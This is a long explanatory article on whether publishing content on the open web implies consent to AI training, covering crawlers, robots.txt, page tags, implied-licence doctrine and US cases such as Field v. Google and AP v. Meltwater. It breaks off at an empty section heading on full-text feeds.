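# Implied consent from open publication and the use of web content to train AI

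## How web publishing, crawling and AI training work

Implied consent from open publication is the idea that someone who puts text or pictures on the open web, without a password or paywall, thereby agrees to some copying by strangers. Search engines have long relied on this idea. It now matters most for training, in which a developer adjusts an AI model's parameters using a large collection of copied works, because much of that collection comes from web pages whose publishers neither gave nor refused permission. Whether their silence counts as permission depends partly on the law and partly on how the web works, because the supposed signs of consent are mostly technical arrangements, such as an open server, a news feed or an empty settings file. Most of these arrangements are older than the AI models now at issue.

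### Copyright and the phrase "publicly available"

Copyright arises automatically under the Berne Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. An author need not register a work or print a notice on it, so a blog post has a copyright owner, or rightholder, as soon as its author saves it. The rightholder is often not the operator of the website where the work appears. For example, a newspaper's site carries agency photographs, and a forum consists of posts written by its users.

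Copyright mainly gives the rightholder control over copying. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), American law gives the owner the exclusive rights to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works such as translations. Anyone else who does one of these things needs either a licence, which is the rightholder's permission, or an exception, which is a rule that allows it without permission. Fair use in the United States is an exception, and the European Union has one for text and data mining. Courts sometimes infer an unstated licence, called an implied licence, from a rightholder's conduct. This is the most familiar legal form of the claim that publishing a work amounts to consent.

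A copier with neither a licence nor an exception can still argue that no protected act took place, either because it took only facts, which copyright does not cover, or because its copy was too brief to count. American appeals courts have disagreed about how long a copy must last. The U.S. Copyright Office contrasts two rulings. The first held that software loaded into a computer's memory was a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose errors. The later one held that pieces of a television stream, held in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds, were not copies.

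AI developers commonly describe their web data as "publicly available". Microsoft's *Data for AI model development*, for example, uses the phrase for material from standard datasets and web crawls, excluding paywalled sources and sites that have opted out through controls Microsoft published. The phrase means that anyone could fetch the page, whether or not anyone agreed to the copying. The Copyright Office gives the example of the Pile, a dataset that several developers have used to train language models. It included two sources that were both available on the internet: Wikipedia, much of whose text carries a Creative Commons licence, and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

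### From a web page to an archive

Even reading a web page involves copying it. A browser requests the page from a server, the server sends it, and the browser keeps a copy in memory, and usually on disk as well, to display it. Anyone who runs an open server must expect at least this much copying. The request includes a name for the program that sent it. The program's operator chooses that name and need not state in the request what they will do with the page.

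A crawler is a program that requests web pages as a browser does, but without a person waiting to read them. It fetches a page, stores it, and follows its links to other pages, where it does the same. The stored page is usually the first copy made in the process of training an AI model.

An RSS feed is a file that a publisher prepares for other programs to fetch. It lists a site's newest items, each with a title, a link and, as the publisher chooses, a summary or the full text. A reader program downloads the file periodically, stores the items and shows them to its user. A publisher who offers a feed clearly expects programs to copy it, and a full-text feed contains whole articles without the page around them. It is much less clear what subscribers may then do with the copies. RSS 2.0, the common version, has an optional free-text field for a copyright notice, but its core format has no field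 where a publisher could permit display and refuse other uses in a form that software could act on.

The most important crawler for AI training is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to supply researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot may find a page through links on other sites, so the page's owner need not have submitted it. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. It reported that the August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed data. Anyone may download that crawl for free, as the servers' full responses or as plain text extracted from them.

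Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, calls Common Crawl the main source of web data for training AI models. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Its share of any one model's training data is harder to determine. Common Crawl says it supplied more than 80% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments into which developers split text) for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The U.S. Copyright Office puts the share of scraped web text at 82%, but it also counts a second scraped collection and weights each source in the training mix.

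This division of labour matters for consent because the company that trains a model may never have visited the publisher's site, and so may never have encountered the terms or signals displayed there. Common Crawl also describes its archive files as unchangeable once written, so a publisher who blocks CCBot today prevents new copies but does not by itself remove those in older crawls. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 American news publishers demanded that the organisation stop the crawling and delete what it already held.

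### The copies that training makes

Several more parties handle a page, and its format changes several times, before a model is trained on it. The table shows these steps for a text; the steps for images are similar.

| Stage | What happens | Resulting copy |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A crawler requests a page and saves the response | The whole page, in the crawler's archive |
| Collecting | A developer downloads the archive, or a dataset that someone else built from it | The page or its text, on the developer's storage |
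| Filtering and cleaning | Software discards duplicates and poor pages, and cuts menus and buttons out of the rest | An edited version of each page that survives |
| Tokenising | Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number | The same text in numerical form |
| Loading | The developer moves the dataset to faster storage | A further copy of the dataset |
| Training | The model processes the text in batches, and software adjusts its parameters | Temporary copies in memory |
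| Finished model | The parameters record patterns and, at times, whole passages | Disputed |

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works clearly involves the right of reproduction, and most respondents to its consultation agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting the dataset after training does not change that analysis. Public reporting suggests that large developers often keep their datasets for later projects.

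Cleaning training data can remove what a rightholder wrote about rights. The Pile's creators stripped copyright information from abstracts of biomedical papers, and Meta told a court that it removed such information from its training data, along with other repetitive text, as a standard procedure. If an article ends with a sentence forbidding AI training, cleaning could delete that sentence and keep the rest of the article in the dataset.

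Whether the finished model is itself a copy remains contested. Some technology groups told the Copyright Office that parameters hold only abstractions from the training works. But one image model, given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near-duplicate of a portrait in its training data. The Office reasoned that the portrait must therefore exist in some form in the parameters, and that each case depends on whether the model has memorised a substantial part of a protected work. American trial courts have ruled both ways, on different allegations. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge called it "nonsensical" to treat the Llama models as infringing works, where the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could output copies of their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* the judge let a similar claim proceed because the artists had alleged enough to suggest that their works remained in the model.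 The answer matters little for the question of consent, because the copies in the earlier rows already require a licence or an exception.

Training also differs from grounding, in which a chatbot draws on web pages to answer a particular question. Engineers and the Copyright Office call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the Office describes two versions. The operator may copy pages into a database beforehand and search it when a question comes in, or the system may fetch pages from a search engine or website at that moment. Both versions copy the page's text and give it to the model with the user's question, without changing the model's parameters. A publisher has reason to treat training and grounding differently. Grounding may show readers a link to the source, or it may make visiting the source unnecessary. A publisher can also stop fresh retrieval by blocking the program that fetches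 pages, but blocking does not undo training that has already happened.

### robots.txt

Site owners mostly address crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names Common Crawl's crawler. The second is a request that it fetch nothing, since every path on the site begins with a slash. The third starts a new group of rules, and its asterisk stands for all crawlers that the file does not mention by name. The fourth is a request that those crawlers keep out of one folder. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, falls under the asterisk. The site's owner has therefore asked Common Crawl, a supplier of training data, to stay away but, perhaps without meaning to, has allowed GPTBot to crawl everything outside that folder.

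The four lines don't mention training. The basic format specifies crawlers and paths, so an owner who objects to a purpose has to know which crawlers collect content for that purpose and list them all. Newer signals, such as the Content Signals that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line about purpose.

The format began as a way to protect servers. In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers swamped websites with rapid requests, or strayed into endless computer-generated pages and scripts that registered votes. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), Martijn Koster was a webmaster whose own site was struggling under the load. He drew up a remedy with other members of a mailing list and announced it in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Koster, 1994) as a method of "guiding robots away" from parts of a server. It was a courtesy between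 people who ran websites and people who ran crawlers, and the agreed text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes it as a common facility that is "not enforced by anybody".

That text also provides that if the file is empty, "all robots will consider themselves welcome". The welcome concerns visits, though someone arguing for implied consent could make much of it. The surrounding text deals with server load and unsuitable pages, and does not discuss what a crawler's operator may later do with its copies. The document also acknowledges that only a server's administrator can maintain the file, not the people who maintain individual documents on the server. A photographer whose picture appears on a magazine's website therefore cannot add her own rules to the magazine's robots.txt.

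The robots.txt convention remained informal for 28 years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that writes technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. The standard specifies how a crawler should read the file. If the owner has written no relevant rule, the crawler may fetch the page. The standard also says, "These rules are not a form of access authorization," and advises owners who want to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password. Both sides of the consent debate can cite that sentence, because it implies that a "Disallow" line does not block access and also undercuts the claim that an "Allow" line or a missing file grants a right. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, point out that the task force's standards create no legal duty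 to adopt them, so any legal force the file has must come from elsewhere, such as contract or copyright law.

### Page tags

Publishers can also set controls on individual pages with robots meta tags. According to Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025), web developers devised these tags in 1996 and later added an equivalent that a server can send with files such as PDFs and images. Publishers use "noindex" to ask search engines to leave a page out of their results, "nofollow" to ask them not to follow its links, and "nosnippet" to ask them not to show an extract. They once used "noarchive" to ask search engines not to offer readers a stored copy. A crawler has to fetch a page before it can read the tag, so it has already made one copy by the time it reads a request to limit copying. It can't read the tag at all if robots.txt has kept it from fetching the page.

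The meaning of these tags has changed since publishers added them. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* lists "noarchive" among the rules that Google Search now ignores, because it no longer offers stored copies. Search Engine Journal reported in February 2026 that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, treats "noarchive" as an instruction to keep a page out of grounding results and the answers of its chatbot, Copilot. A publisher who added the tag years ago to suppress a stored copy has therefore opted out of an AI product at Microsoft, while the tag has no effect on Google Search. "Nosnippet" now also prevents Google from using a page as direct input to its AI-written search summaries. This gives publishers a control on grounding, but Google's list includes no tag for training.

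Publishers do several things that a stranger might interpret as consent. They put pages on publicly accessible servers, send out full articles in feeds, leave robots.txt empty and omit opt-out tags. Each of these practices invites some copying by browsers, feed readers or search engines, and all of them were established before anyone trained chatbots on the copied material. The issue is which of these practices, if any, allow a stranger to conclude that the rightholder permits copying for training.

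## What the law counts as an implied licence

American courts deciding whether a rightholder's conduct amounts to permission often start from a patent dispute over radio parts, although the principle that conduct can show consent is older. During the First World War, the US government wanted General Electric and other makers to supply large numbers of audions, an early kind of vacuum tube. The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T), which held rights under the patents, told the army it would not interfere, provided that AT&T waived none of its claims and the government settled all patent questions later. AT&T then handed over drawings and blueprints and let the government's experts watch its production. The De Forest company, which could also license the government, sued for infringement. Its claim would fail if AT&T had already given permission.

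Writing for the Supreme Court in *De Forest Radio Telephone Company v. United States*, Taft (1927) held that AT&T had granted an implied licence. An owner need not grant a licence formally. A licence also arises when the owner's conduct is such that another person "may properly infer that the owner consents", and that person acts on it. AT&T's wish to settle the money later did not change the result. Whether such a licence is free or carries a reasonable price depends on the circumstances, but any later dispute between the two sides is about a contract. An owner who assists a copier and reserves only the question of payment can therefore lose the right to sue for infringement.

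### The three-part test and its loosening

Copyright courts took a narrower test from a dispute over special effects. Larry Cohen, a maker of low-budget horror films, commissioned seven shots for *The Stuff* without discussing copyright with the effects company. He disliked one shot and paid only half its price, but put the footage in the film anyway. The company argued that he had no right to use it until he paid in full. In *Effects Associates, Inc. v. Cohen*, Kozinski (1990) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He found an implied licence because the company had made the footage at Cohen's request and handed it over, intending him to copy and distribute it. Cohen had paid almost $56,000 for footage that would have been useless to him without a licence. The company could still sue for the unpaid $8,000 or so as a breach of contract.

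*What Exactly Are You Implying?* (Newman, 2014) traces how the Seventh Circuit turned those facts into a general test in 1996. An implied licence exists under this test when one person requests a work, another makes and delivers it, and the maker intends the requester to copy and distribute it. *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (Pomerantz, 2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that adopted the test. Applied strictly, the test excludes almost all implied licences on the open web, because nobody asks a blogger to write a post and the blogger doesn't deliver it to anyone in particular.

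Several courts have since loosened the test. In *MidlevelU, Inc. v. ACI Information Group*, a case about an index built from blogs' RSS feeds, Pryor (2021) held for the Eleventh Circuit that the test describes only one way to create a licence, the one that suits commissioned work. A licence depends on the owner's permission, whoever had the idea for the work. Pomerantz finds the same change in the First, Fifth, Ninth and Federal Circuits, where judges now consider the parties' conduct as a whole and look especially for an intention to permit the use, which they infer from outward facts. Newman cites a 2003 First Circuit ruling that the supposed licensee's own belief is not decisive.

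The defendant in *MidlevelU* lost even under the wider approach. Pryor cites a Second Circuit decision from 2000 and a Seventh Circuit decision from 2016 that support a narrower one. The Supreme Court has not settled the question for copyright, so whether a blogger can grant an implied licence to strangers may depend on which court hears the case.

### Proof, exclusivity and revocation

An implied licence is a defence, so the alleged infringer has to prove it. In a dispute over training, that would be the developer.

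An implied licence can only be non-exclusive, because the Copyright Act requires a signed document for any transfer of copyright ownership and counts an exclusive licence as a transfer. Kozinski explained that the signature protects creators from giving their copyright away inadvertently. A non-exclusive licence needs no signed document, so an owner can grant one by speech or conduct. A developer with an implied licence to copy a newspaper's articles could not stop rival developers from copying them, and the newspaper could still sell licences to those rivals.

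A rightholder can usually withdraw an implied licence at any time. According to Newman, filing a lawsuit withdraws it if the rightholder has not already done so. The licensee may get a reasonable time to stop. When a lawyer employed by the city of Detroit objected to the city's use of a case-management program he had written and installed, the court allowed the city time to move its data to another system. Copying done under the licence before its withdrawal remains lawful.

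Payment or a commission can make a licence irrevocable if the parties' dealings show a promise not to revoke it. Newman compares Cohen to a man who has bought hay that lies on the seller's land. The seller may not then lock him out. Neither ground helps a developer that collected a blogger's posts without paying or asking for them. If the blogger ever gave an implied licence, a clear objection would ordinarily end it for future copies, including new copies that the developer makes from an old dataset.

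### Ideas that resemble an implied licence

People who argue that publication amounts to consent often mean one of several related things, which differ in what the rightholder has done and what the copier gains.

| Idea | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express licence | The rightholder states the permission, and usually its limits, in words | A photographer posts a picture under a Creative Commons licence |
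| Implied licence | The rightholder's conduct shows permission | An effects company delivers footage that a director ordered for a film |
| Estoppel | A court bars a claim because the rightholder misled the copier | A programmer hears a firm say that it needs no licence for her code, keeps quiet while it builds a product on the code, and then sues |
| Abandonment | The rightholder gives up the copyright itself, towards everyone | A novelist announces that she surrenders all rights in her book |
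| Hypothetical consent | The rightholder gave no permission but would have done so if asked | A poet who agrees to every reprint finds a poem in a magazine that never asked |
| Mere tolerance | The rightholder leaves a use alone for now but keeps the right to sue | A patent owner tells an infringer that he will not try to stop the use but will sue over it later |

The effects company had argued that an implied licence is a form of estoppel, and that Cohen did not deserve it because he had not paid. Kozinski disagreed. As Newman explains, an implied licence is an exercise of the owner's power to permit a use, whereas estoppel is a remedy against an owner who has taken advantage of someone's mistake. Estoppel binds anyone who later acquires the copyright. It usually requires that the owner knew of the infringement and that the copier was harmed by relying on the owner's conduct, and a publisher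 who has never heard of a crawler has not misled its operator.

Tolerance is harder to distinguish from permission. The patent owner in the table, whom Taft contrasted with AT&T, has announced the lawsuit in advance. Most owners who tolerate copying announce nothing, and the Seventh Circuit has written that a "lack of objection" can be enough for consent. Newman argues that silence permits a use when it conveys that the owner knows about the use and accepts it for now. On that view, a rightholder who does not know about the copying has not permitted it by failing to complain.

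### Permission or contract

Judges and scholars also disagree about what kind of legal relation an implied licence creates. Pomerantz treats it as an outgrowth of contract law. Kozinski likened it to an implied contract in the yogurt case, but suggested in *Foad Consulting* (2001) that it might have nothing to do with contract. In *A License is not a "Contract not to Sue"* (2012), Newman argued that a licence is a form of property interest, and he later extended the argument to implied licences. A landowner who lets a neighbour cross her field lifts the neighbour's duty to keep out, even if they strike no bargain. In Newman's view, a copyright owner who permits copying likewise lifts the duty not to copy, and courts should compare implied licences with the implied consent that lets a customer walk into a shop. German courts have used a related idea, bare consent, in cases about image search.

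This matters for the web because a blogger and a crawler's operator exchange no messages and promise each other nothing. A contract requires agreement, and normally each side gives something in return, so a strict contract theory would rule out nearly every implied licence between them. Under Newman's theory, the owner's conduct is enough. He explains *Field v. Google* (2006) this way, since the trial court inferred permission for a search engine's stored copies although the parties had never dealt with each other.

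The property theory also gives more weight to refusals. A term that only one side proposed does not become part of a contract, but it can still show that the owner withheld permission. Newman cites an architect who defeated a claimed licence with two draft contracts that the client never signed. By the same reasoning, a notice against AI training could defeat a developer's claim to an implied licence even if the developer never agreed to it. Whether the notice also imposes a duty on the developer is a separate question.

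The theory also affects which law applies. The majority in *Foad* used California contract law to decide whether an engineering firm had licensed its plans. If, as Newman argues, a licence is permission to use property created by federal law, federal courts should develop one set of rules for the whole country. He points out that they mostly do so already. His account fits dealings between strangers better than the contract theory does, but some courts have required a "meeting of the minds", and a developer could not count on avoiding it.

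Normally, anyone who wants to use another person's property has to ask. Custom can shift that burden to the owner, as when a shopkeeper has to put up a sign to keep out people who only want to look around. Newman infers permission from a custom only if people can reasonably understand the owner's activity as an invitation to the use, the owner could realistically refrain from the activity, and the owner has an accessible way to refuse. He contrasts web search with Google's scanning of library books. Authors did not invite scanning by having their books printed, and they could not have benefited from their copyright without publishing.

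These requirements also distinguish an implied licence from a compulsory one, which involves no consent because the owner cannot refuse it. For example, American law allows any musician to record a song that has already appeared on an authorised recording, for a set fee, even if the songwriter objects. Newman opposes proposals for courts to use implied licences to reach similar results against an owner's wishes.

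### When silence is consent

Political philosophers face a similar question about citizens who never agreed to obey their government. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. The American philosopher A. John Simmons replied in *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976) that silence and inactivity express consent only under certain conditions.

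In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) gives the example of a company chairman who proposes moving a board meeting to Tuesday morning and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the board has consented. The silence counts as consent only if the members know that their consent is called for, how to object, and when the period for objecting ends. That period must be reasonable, and objecting must be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm them. Simmons also imagines a chairman who requires objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, in which case the members' silence would not show whether they agreed.

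Simmons separates a "sign of consent", by which someone expresses an intention to consent, from acts that merely "imply consent". The second phrase can mislead readers familiar with copyright law, because Simmons uses it for acts that are not consent. Some of these acts show only that a person would have agreed if asked, which is hypothetical consent, while others bind people as if they had agreed. For example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having consented to them. According to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, the 1976 paper also distinguishes the act of consenting from an attitude of approval. A blogger who approves of language models has not thereby licensed anyone to copy the blog.

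Other philosophers require less for consent. Joseph Raz thought a person could consent without intending to take on an obligation. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives the example of park visitors who have notice that everyone who enters must follow the rules, and who go in simply to enjoy themselves. Raz requires only that people believe that their behaviour will change what others may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) goes further and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That proposal concerns the legitimacy of governments, and applying it to private property would need a separate defence.

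Copyright law is also less demanding than Simmons about the owner's intentions. He insists that consent be intentional, to protect people from binding themselves unknowingly. Newman accepts that a court may find a licence the owner did not intend to give, if the owner's conduct justified others in inferring one. This protects strangers, who are bound by copyright but cannot investigate each owner's private wishes. A claim of implied consent to training has to satisfy at least the legal test.

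### A reconstruction in five premises

Together, the court decisions and the philosophy suggest what a sound argument from publication to permission would need. The following version is a reconstruction, which none of these judges or scholars sets out in this form:

1. The rightholder did something, such as publishing a work on an open website.
2. Among publishers and copiers, that act has a settled meaning: it permits certain uses.
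3. The rightholder knew this.
4. The copier's use is one of those uses.
5. The rightholder did not say otherwise.

If all five premises hold, the copier can properly infer permission and has a licence until the rightholder withdraws it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

*The rightholder acted.* Often someone other than the rightholder put the work online. A magazine that publishes a photographer's picture may have only a licence to show it. Newman notes that American courts have long held that a licensee cannot pass its rights on without the owner's express permission, though they have made exceptions, mainly for commissioned projects. The magazine's choice to publish the picture openly is therefore poor evidence of what the photographer permits. The premise is much easier to establish for a blogger who writes and hosts her own posts.

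Opponents can argue that open publication is only an invitation to read. Under the Copyright Act, handing over a copy does not by itself convey rights in the work. Otherwise, as Newman observes, authors could not give away a single copy without losing their copyright protection. He cites a Florida federal court, which held in 2008 that posting a humorous quiz on an open web page did not license others to copy it. Custom can give open publication a further meaning, as it did for search engines, but only if publishers share in the custom. If large-scale copying alone could establish a custom, copiers could create their own permission by ignoring everyone else's rights.

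*The rightholder knew.* Many people who publish online know little about crawlers, and someone who posted a story in 2009 could hardly have known that developers would later treat the post as consent to training. A developer can reply that courts may presume knowledge of a well-known custom. Newman thinks the court in *Field* would have done so if the plaintiff had not admitted knowing how search engines worked. But Simmons would not count permission inferred from presumed knowledge as consent. It rests instead on a rule about who has to speak first, and the rule's defenders would have to show that it saves most people trouble without harming rightholders too much.

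Even a genuine licence covers only some uses. In *Oddo v. Ries* (1984), on which Kozinski relied, a writer gave his business partner a manuscript about restoring Ford pickup trucks, which drew on the writer's earlier articles. The partner had an implied licence to publish that manuscript. He was dissatisfied with it and hired someone else to rework it, then infringed the writer's copyright by publishing the new version, which still contained large parts of the old one. If a revised book about the same trucks went beyond the licence, rightholders have a strong basis for arguing that training goes beyond permission to read or index a page.

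*The rightholder did not say otherwise.* Silence is weak evidence of consent if the rightholder had no practical way to object. A crawler's operator normally asks the publisher nothing and sets no deadline for objecting, and a photographer whose work appears in a magazine cannot edit the magazine's robots.txt file. Other rightholders do object, in a site's terms or in a line beneath an article. A developer that gets its text from Common Crawl may never see the terms, and its cleaning software may delete the line. The developer can answer that nobody could read millions of differently worded notices, so rightholders should use a standard signal. That demand is reasonable where a signal for training exists and the rightholder controls the site, but it is a poor excuse if the developer's own software removed the objection, because the developer could not "properly" infer consent from the remaining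 text.

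## American cases on search caches, news clippings and RSS feeds

Between 2006 and 2021, judges in four American cases considered whether people who put text on the open web had licensed companies to copy it by machine. Two cases concerned the stored copies of web pages that search engines used to offer beside their results, and both judges found an implied licence. The other two concerned companies that sold extracts or summaries of other people's articles, and both companies lost. The websites were open to crawlers in all four cases, so open access alone cannot explain why the results differed.

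### Google's cached pages

Blake Field, a lawyer and author in Nevada, wrote 51 works over three days in January 2004, registered their copyrights and posted them on a free personal website. His robots.txt file allowed every crawler because he wanted search engines to list the site. Google's crawler copied the pages, and its search results showed a prominent link to each page on Field's site and a smaller link, marked "Cached", to Google's stored copy. Field could have suppressed the "Cached" link with a "noarchive" tag, but he left the tag out and sued Google for $2.55 million, or $50,000 a work.

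In *Blake A. Field v. Google Inc.*, the federal trial court in Nevada found that Field had set out to "manufacture a claim" and make money from a standard practice (Jones, 2006). Field's own testimony decided much of the case. He admitted he had known that Google would show cached links unless he told it not to, that a tag on his pages would stop them, and that Google had a process for removing them. Google's expert testified, without contradiction, that the tag was a well-known industry standard and that Google reasonably took its absence as permission. Jones concluded that Field had consciously decided to permit the use. On this reasoning, silence can amount to consent where the rightholder "knows of the use and encourages it".

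Field had an unusually easy way to refuse, since adding the tag took seconds. A publisher who used it stayed in Google's search results and lost only the cached link, and one version of the tag applied only to Google. Google published instructions, honoured the tag, and took down the cached links to Field's pages as soon as it learned of his lawsuit, before he served it. Jones also noted that Google could not have asked the owners of billions of pages for permission one by one, and that the industry had developed signals like the tag so that owners could state their preferences automatically.

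The ruling in Field v. Google is narrower than later defendants suggested. Field objected only to the copy that a reader received after clicking "Cached", not to the copy that Google's crawler made. Judge Jones held that the reader made the "Cached" copy, so Google had not directly infringed. The implied licence was a fallback in case that holding was wrong, alongside estoppel, fair use and a statutory safe harbour that barred damages for temporary storage. Jones also did not have to decide how the ruling would apply to a publisher who had never heard of the "no-archive" tag.

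The estoppel holding is also hard to reconcile with the licence holding. In finding a licence, Jones treated Field as having chosen to permit cached links, but in finding an estoppel, he described Field as hiding an "unstated desire" not to have them, which misled Google. Both can be true only if a licence depends on the owner's outward conduct and not on private wishes.

### Yahoo, Microsoft and the effect of a lawsuit

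Two years later, a second trial court, a federal court in Pennsylvania, openly adopted that view in *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (McLaughlin, 2008). Gordon Roy Parker, who represented himself, had published *Outfoxing the Foxes* and other works on a free website, and he sued Yahoo and Microsoft over the cached copies in their search engines. The court decided the licence question from Parker's complaint alone, before either side had presented evidence. McLaughlin explained that Field's scheme to make money was irrelevant to whether he had granted a licence, because the test is how a publisher's conduct looked to the copier.

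Parker wrote in his complaint that both companies honoured electronic opt-out protocols and removed pages on request, and that he had used neither option. McLaughlin took this to suggest that Parker knew the search engines would display copies unless he acted. The companies could therefore infer from his silence that he knew of the caching and encouraged it.

This inference is weaker than the one in *Field*. Field had admitted his knowledge under questioning, whereas McLaughlin inferred Parker's from a paragraph of a complaint Parker had drafted without a lawyer. Yahoo and Microsoft also argued that Parker should have used robots.txt, a less precise signal than the one in *Field*. By Yahoo's own description, robots.txt tells search engines to leave a page out of their results, so a writer who used it to prevent caching would also have lost his place in search results. Parker could, however,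 have objected without that loss by writing to the companies.

Parker replied that he had registered his works and put a copyright notice on his website, so the companies should have known that they had no licence. McLaughlin rejected this argument and also recognised a second, more general licence. Parker had authorised internet users at large to view his work, and to make the incidental copies that viewing requires, by publishing it without a registration page or any other barrier. His copyright notice did not revoke that permission. This licence arose from open publication alone and did not depend on his knowing about any protocol.

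McLaughlin did not decide whether Parker's lawsuit had ended the search engines' licence. Parker alleged that both companies kept displaying his works after he sued, and McLaughlin cited earlier rulings that filing a lawsuit may revoke a licence for which the owner received nothing. McLaughlin concluded that continued display "might constitute direct infringement" and let that part of the claim proceed because the companies had not addressed the point in their briefs. In a later brief, Microsoft described use over Parker's objection as the only undecided issue. It asked the court to declare that Parker had licensed it, and argued that he should have sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act instead of suing.

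McLaughlin also held that Parker could not challenge the search engines' initial copying of his pages for indexing, because he had already lost a similar case against Google. So neither cache case required a judge to decide whether publishers license the copy a crawler makes when it first visits a page.

### News extracts and the argument for an opt-out licence

Companies other than search engines soon claimed the same permission. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company founded in Norway, ran crawlers that scanned about 162,000 news websites a day. Its customers, mostly public relations and communications staff, paid thousands of dollars a year for reports on topics they chose. For each matching article, the reports included the headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening, and usually about 140 more around the customer's search term. The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative,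 sued Meltwater in February 2012 over 33 of its articles.

AP earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year by licensing its journalism, and it sold licences for uses like Meltwater's. One allowed a competing clipping service to distribute headlines and the first 140 characters of AP stories. Most AP articles appeared on the websites of newspapers and other licensees. Meltwater argued that AP had given it an implied licence by not requiring those websites to block crawlers with robots.txt.

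While the suit was pending, Jasiewicz (2012), in *Copyright Protection in an Opt-Out World*, urged courts to accept a version of this argument. Jasiewicz argues that the rule that copiers must ask first arose partly because, with the technology of the time, owners could grant permission to individuals more easily than they could hunt for infringers. The internet made searching easy, and its designers built it as an open network where owners must take technical steps to exclude people. On this view, a publisher who objects should say so in robots.txt, which takes almost no effort. American law has long expected authors to take some steps to protect themselves, such as registering a work before suing over it.

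Jasiewicz's main contribution is the argument that if publishers grant a licence by leaving robots.txt open to crawlers, they should be able to withhold it by closing the file. A news aggregator that ignored the file would then face liability for copyright infringement, so newspapers could offer aggregators a choice between paying and staying out. Jasiewicz points to Agence France-Presse, which sued Google over Google News in 2005 and settled in a deal that included a licence.

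Jasiewicz's proposal would help publishers only against copying that goes beyond fair use, and Jasiewicz believes that fair use typically protects the excerpts that aggregators display. A copier whose use is fair needs no licence, so newspapers would gain little bargaining power by withholding one. Jasiewicz also describes *Field* as a ruling that Google could index websites, although the plaintiff had complained only about cached links.

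Cote (2013), writing for a federal trial court in New York, rejected Meltwater's defences in *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* Cote assumed that search engines make fair use of the pages they copy, but ruled that Meltwater's extracts were not fair use. Meltwater therefore needed a licence, and Cote gave several reasons why the absence of a robots.txt block did not amount to one.

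Meltwater's argument would have reversed the burden of proof by requiring rightholders to prevent unauthorised copying, when the law requires the copier to show that it had permission. Judge Cote also required a "meeting of the minds", but AP and Meltwater had had almost no contact before the lawsuit. AP's licensees could not have consented on its behalf either, because their agreements did not let them sublicense its articles.

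Cote then reasoned that if a missing robots.txt file were a licence, it would cover every crawler equally, whether the operator used the pages publicly or inside a closed subscription service. Meltwater offered no evidence that publishers could use robots.txt to specify which uses they allowed, or how much copying. AP would also have struggled to use the file as Meltwater proposed, because it had licensed some companies to scrape its stories and would have needed new files on every licensee's website whenever its customers changed. A list of unwelcome crawlers would have been no easier to maintain, because a publisher can hardly identify every crawler on the web. And if a missing file were a licence, websites worried about copying would have to turn crawlers away, although most of them want search engines to visit.

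Finally, Meltwater had reserved the right to ignore a robots.txt file that excluded it, and had not offered to remove articles on request. The search engines in the cache cases, by contrast, would have complied if the publishers had objected. A publisher's silence is little evidence of what it wants if the copier feels free to disregard an objection.

Meltwater's estoppel defense, which claimed that AP had misled it by staying quiet, also failed. Many of the licensees' websites carried terms that prohibited commercial use. At least once, Meltwater knew of such terms and still took an AP article from the site a month later. In 2007, AP had also sued one of Meltwater's competitors over similar copying. Cote held that AP did not have to install a paywall or a robots.txt block before enforcing its rights.

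Not every court requires a meeting of the minds, so Cote's objections about ambiguity and about Meltwater's reserved right to ignore refusals carry more weight. Both affect whether a copier could properly infer permission from silence, which matters under any theory of implied licence.

The ruling worried supporters of open search. The First Amendment Coalition reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called it "troubling" and disputed Cote's refusal to treat robots.txt as a way to give permission. Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* warned that the same reasoning could be applied to a basic search engine. Cote had partly answered that concern by noting that a crawler making fair use of a website does not need an implied licence. A search engine would therefore be at risk only if its fair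 use defence also failed.

### A blog's full-text feed

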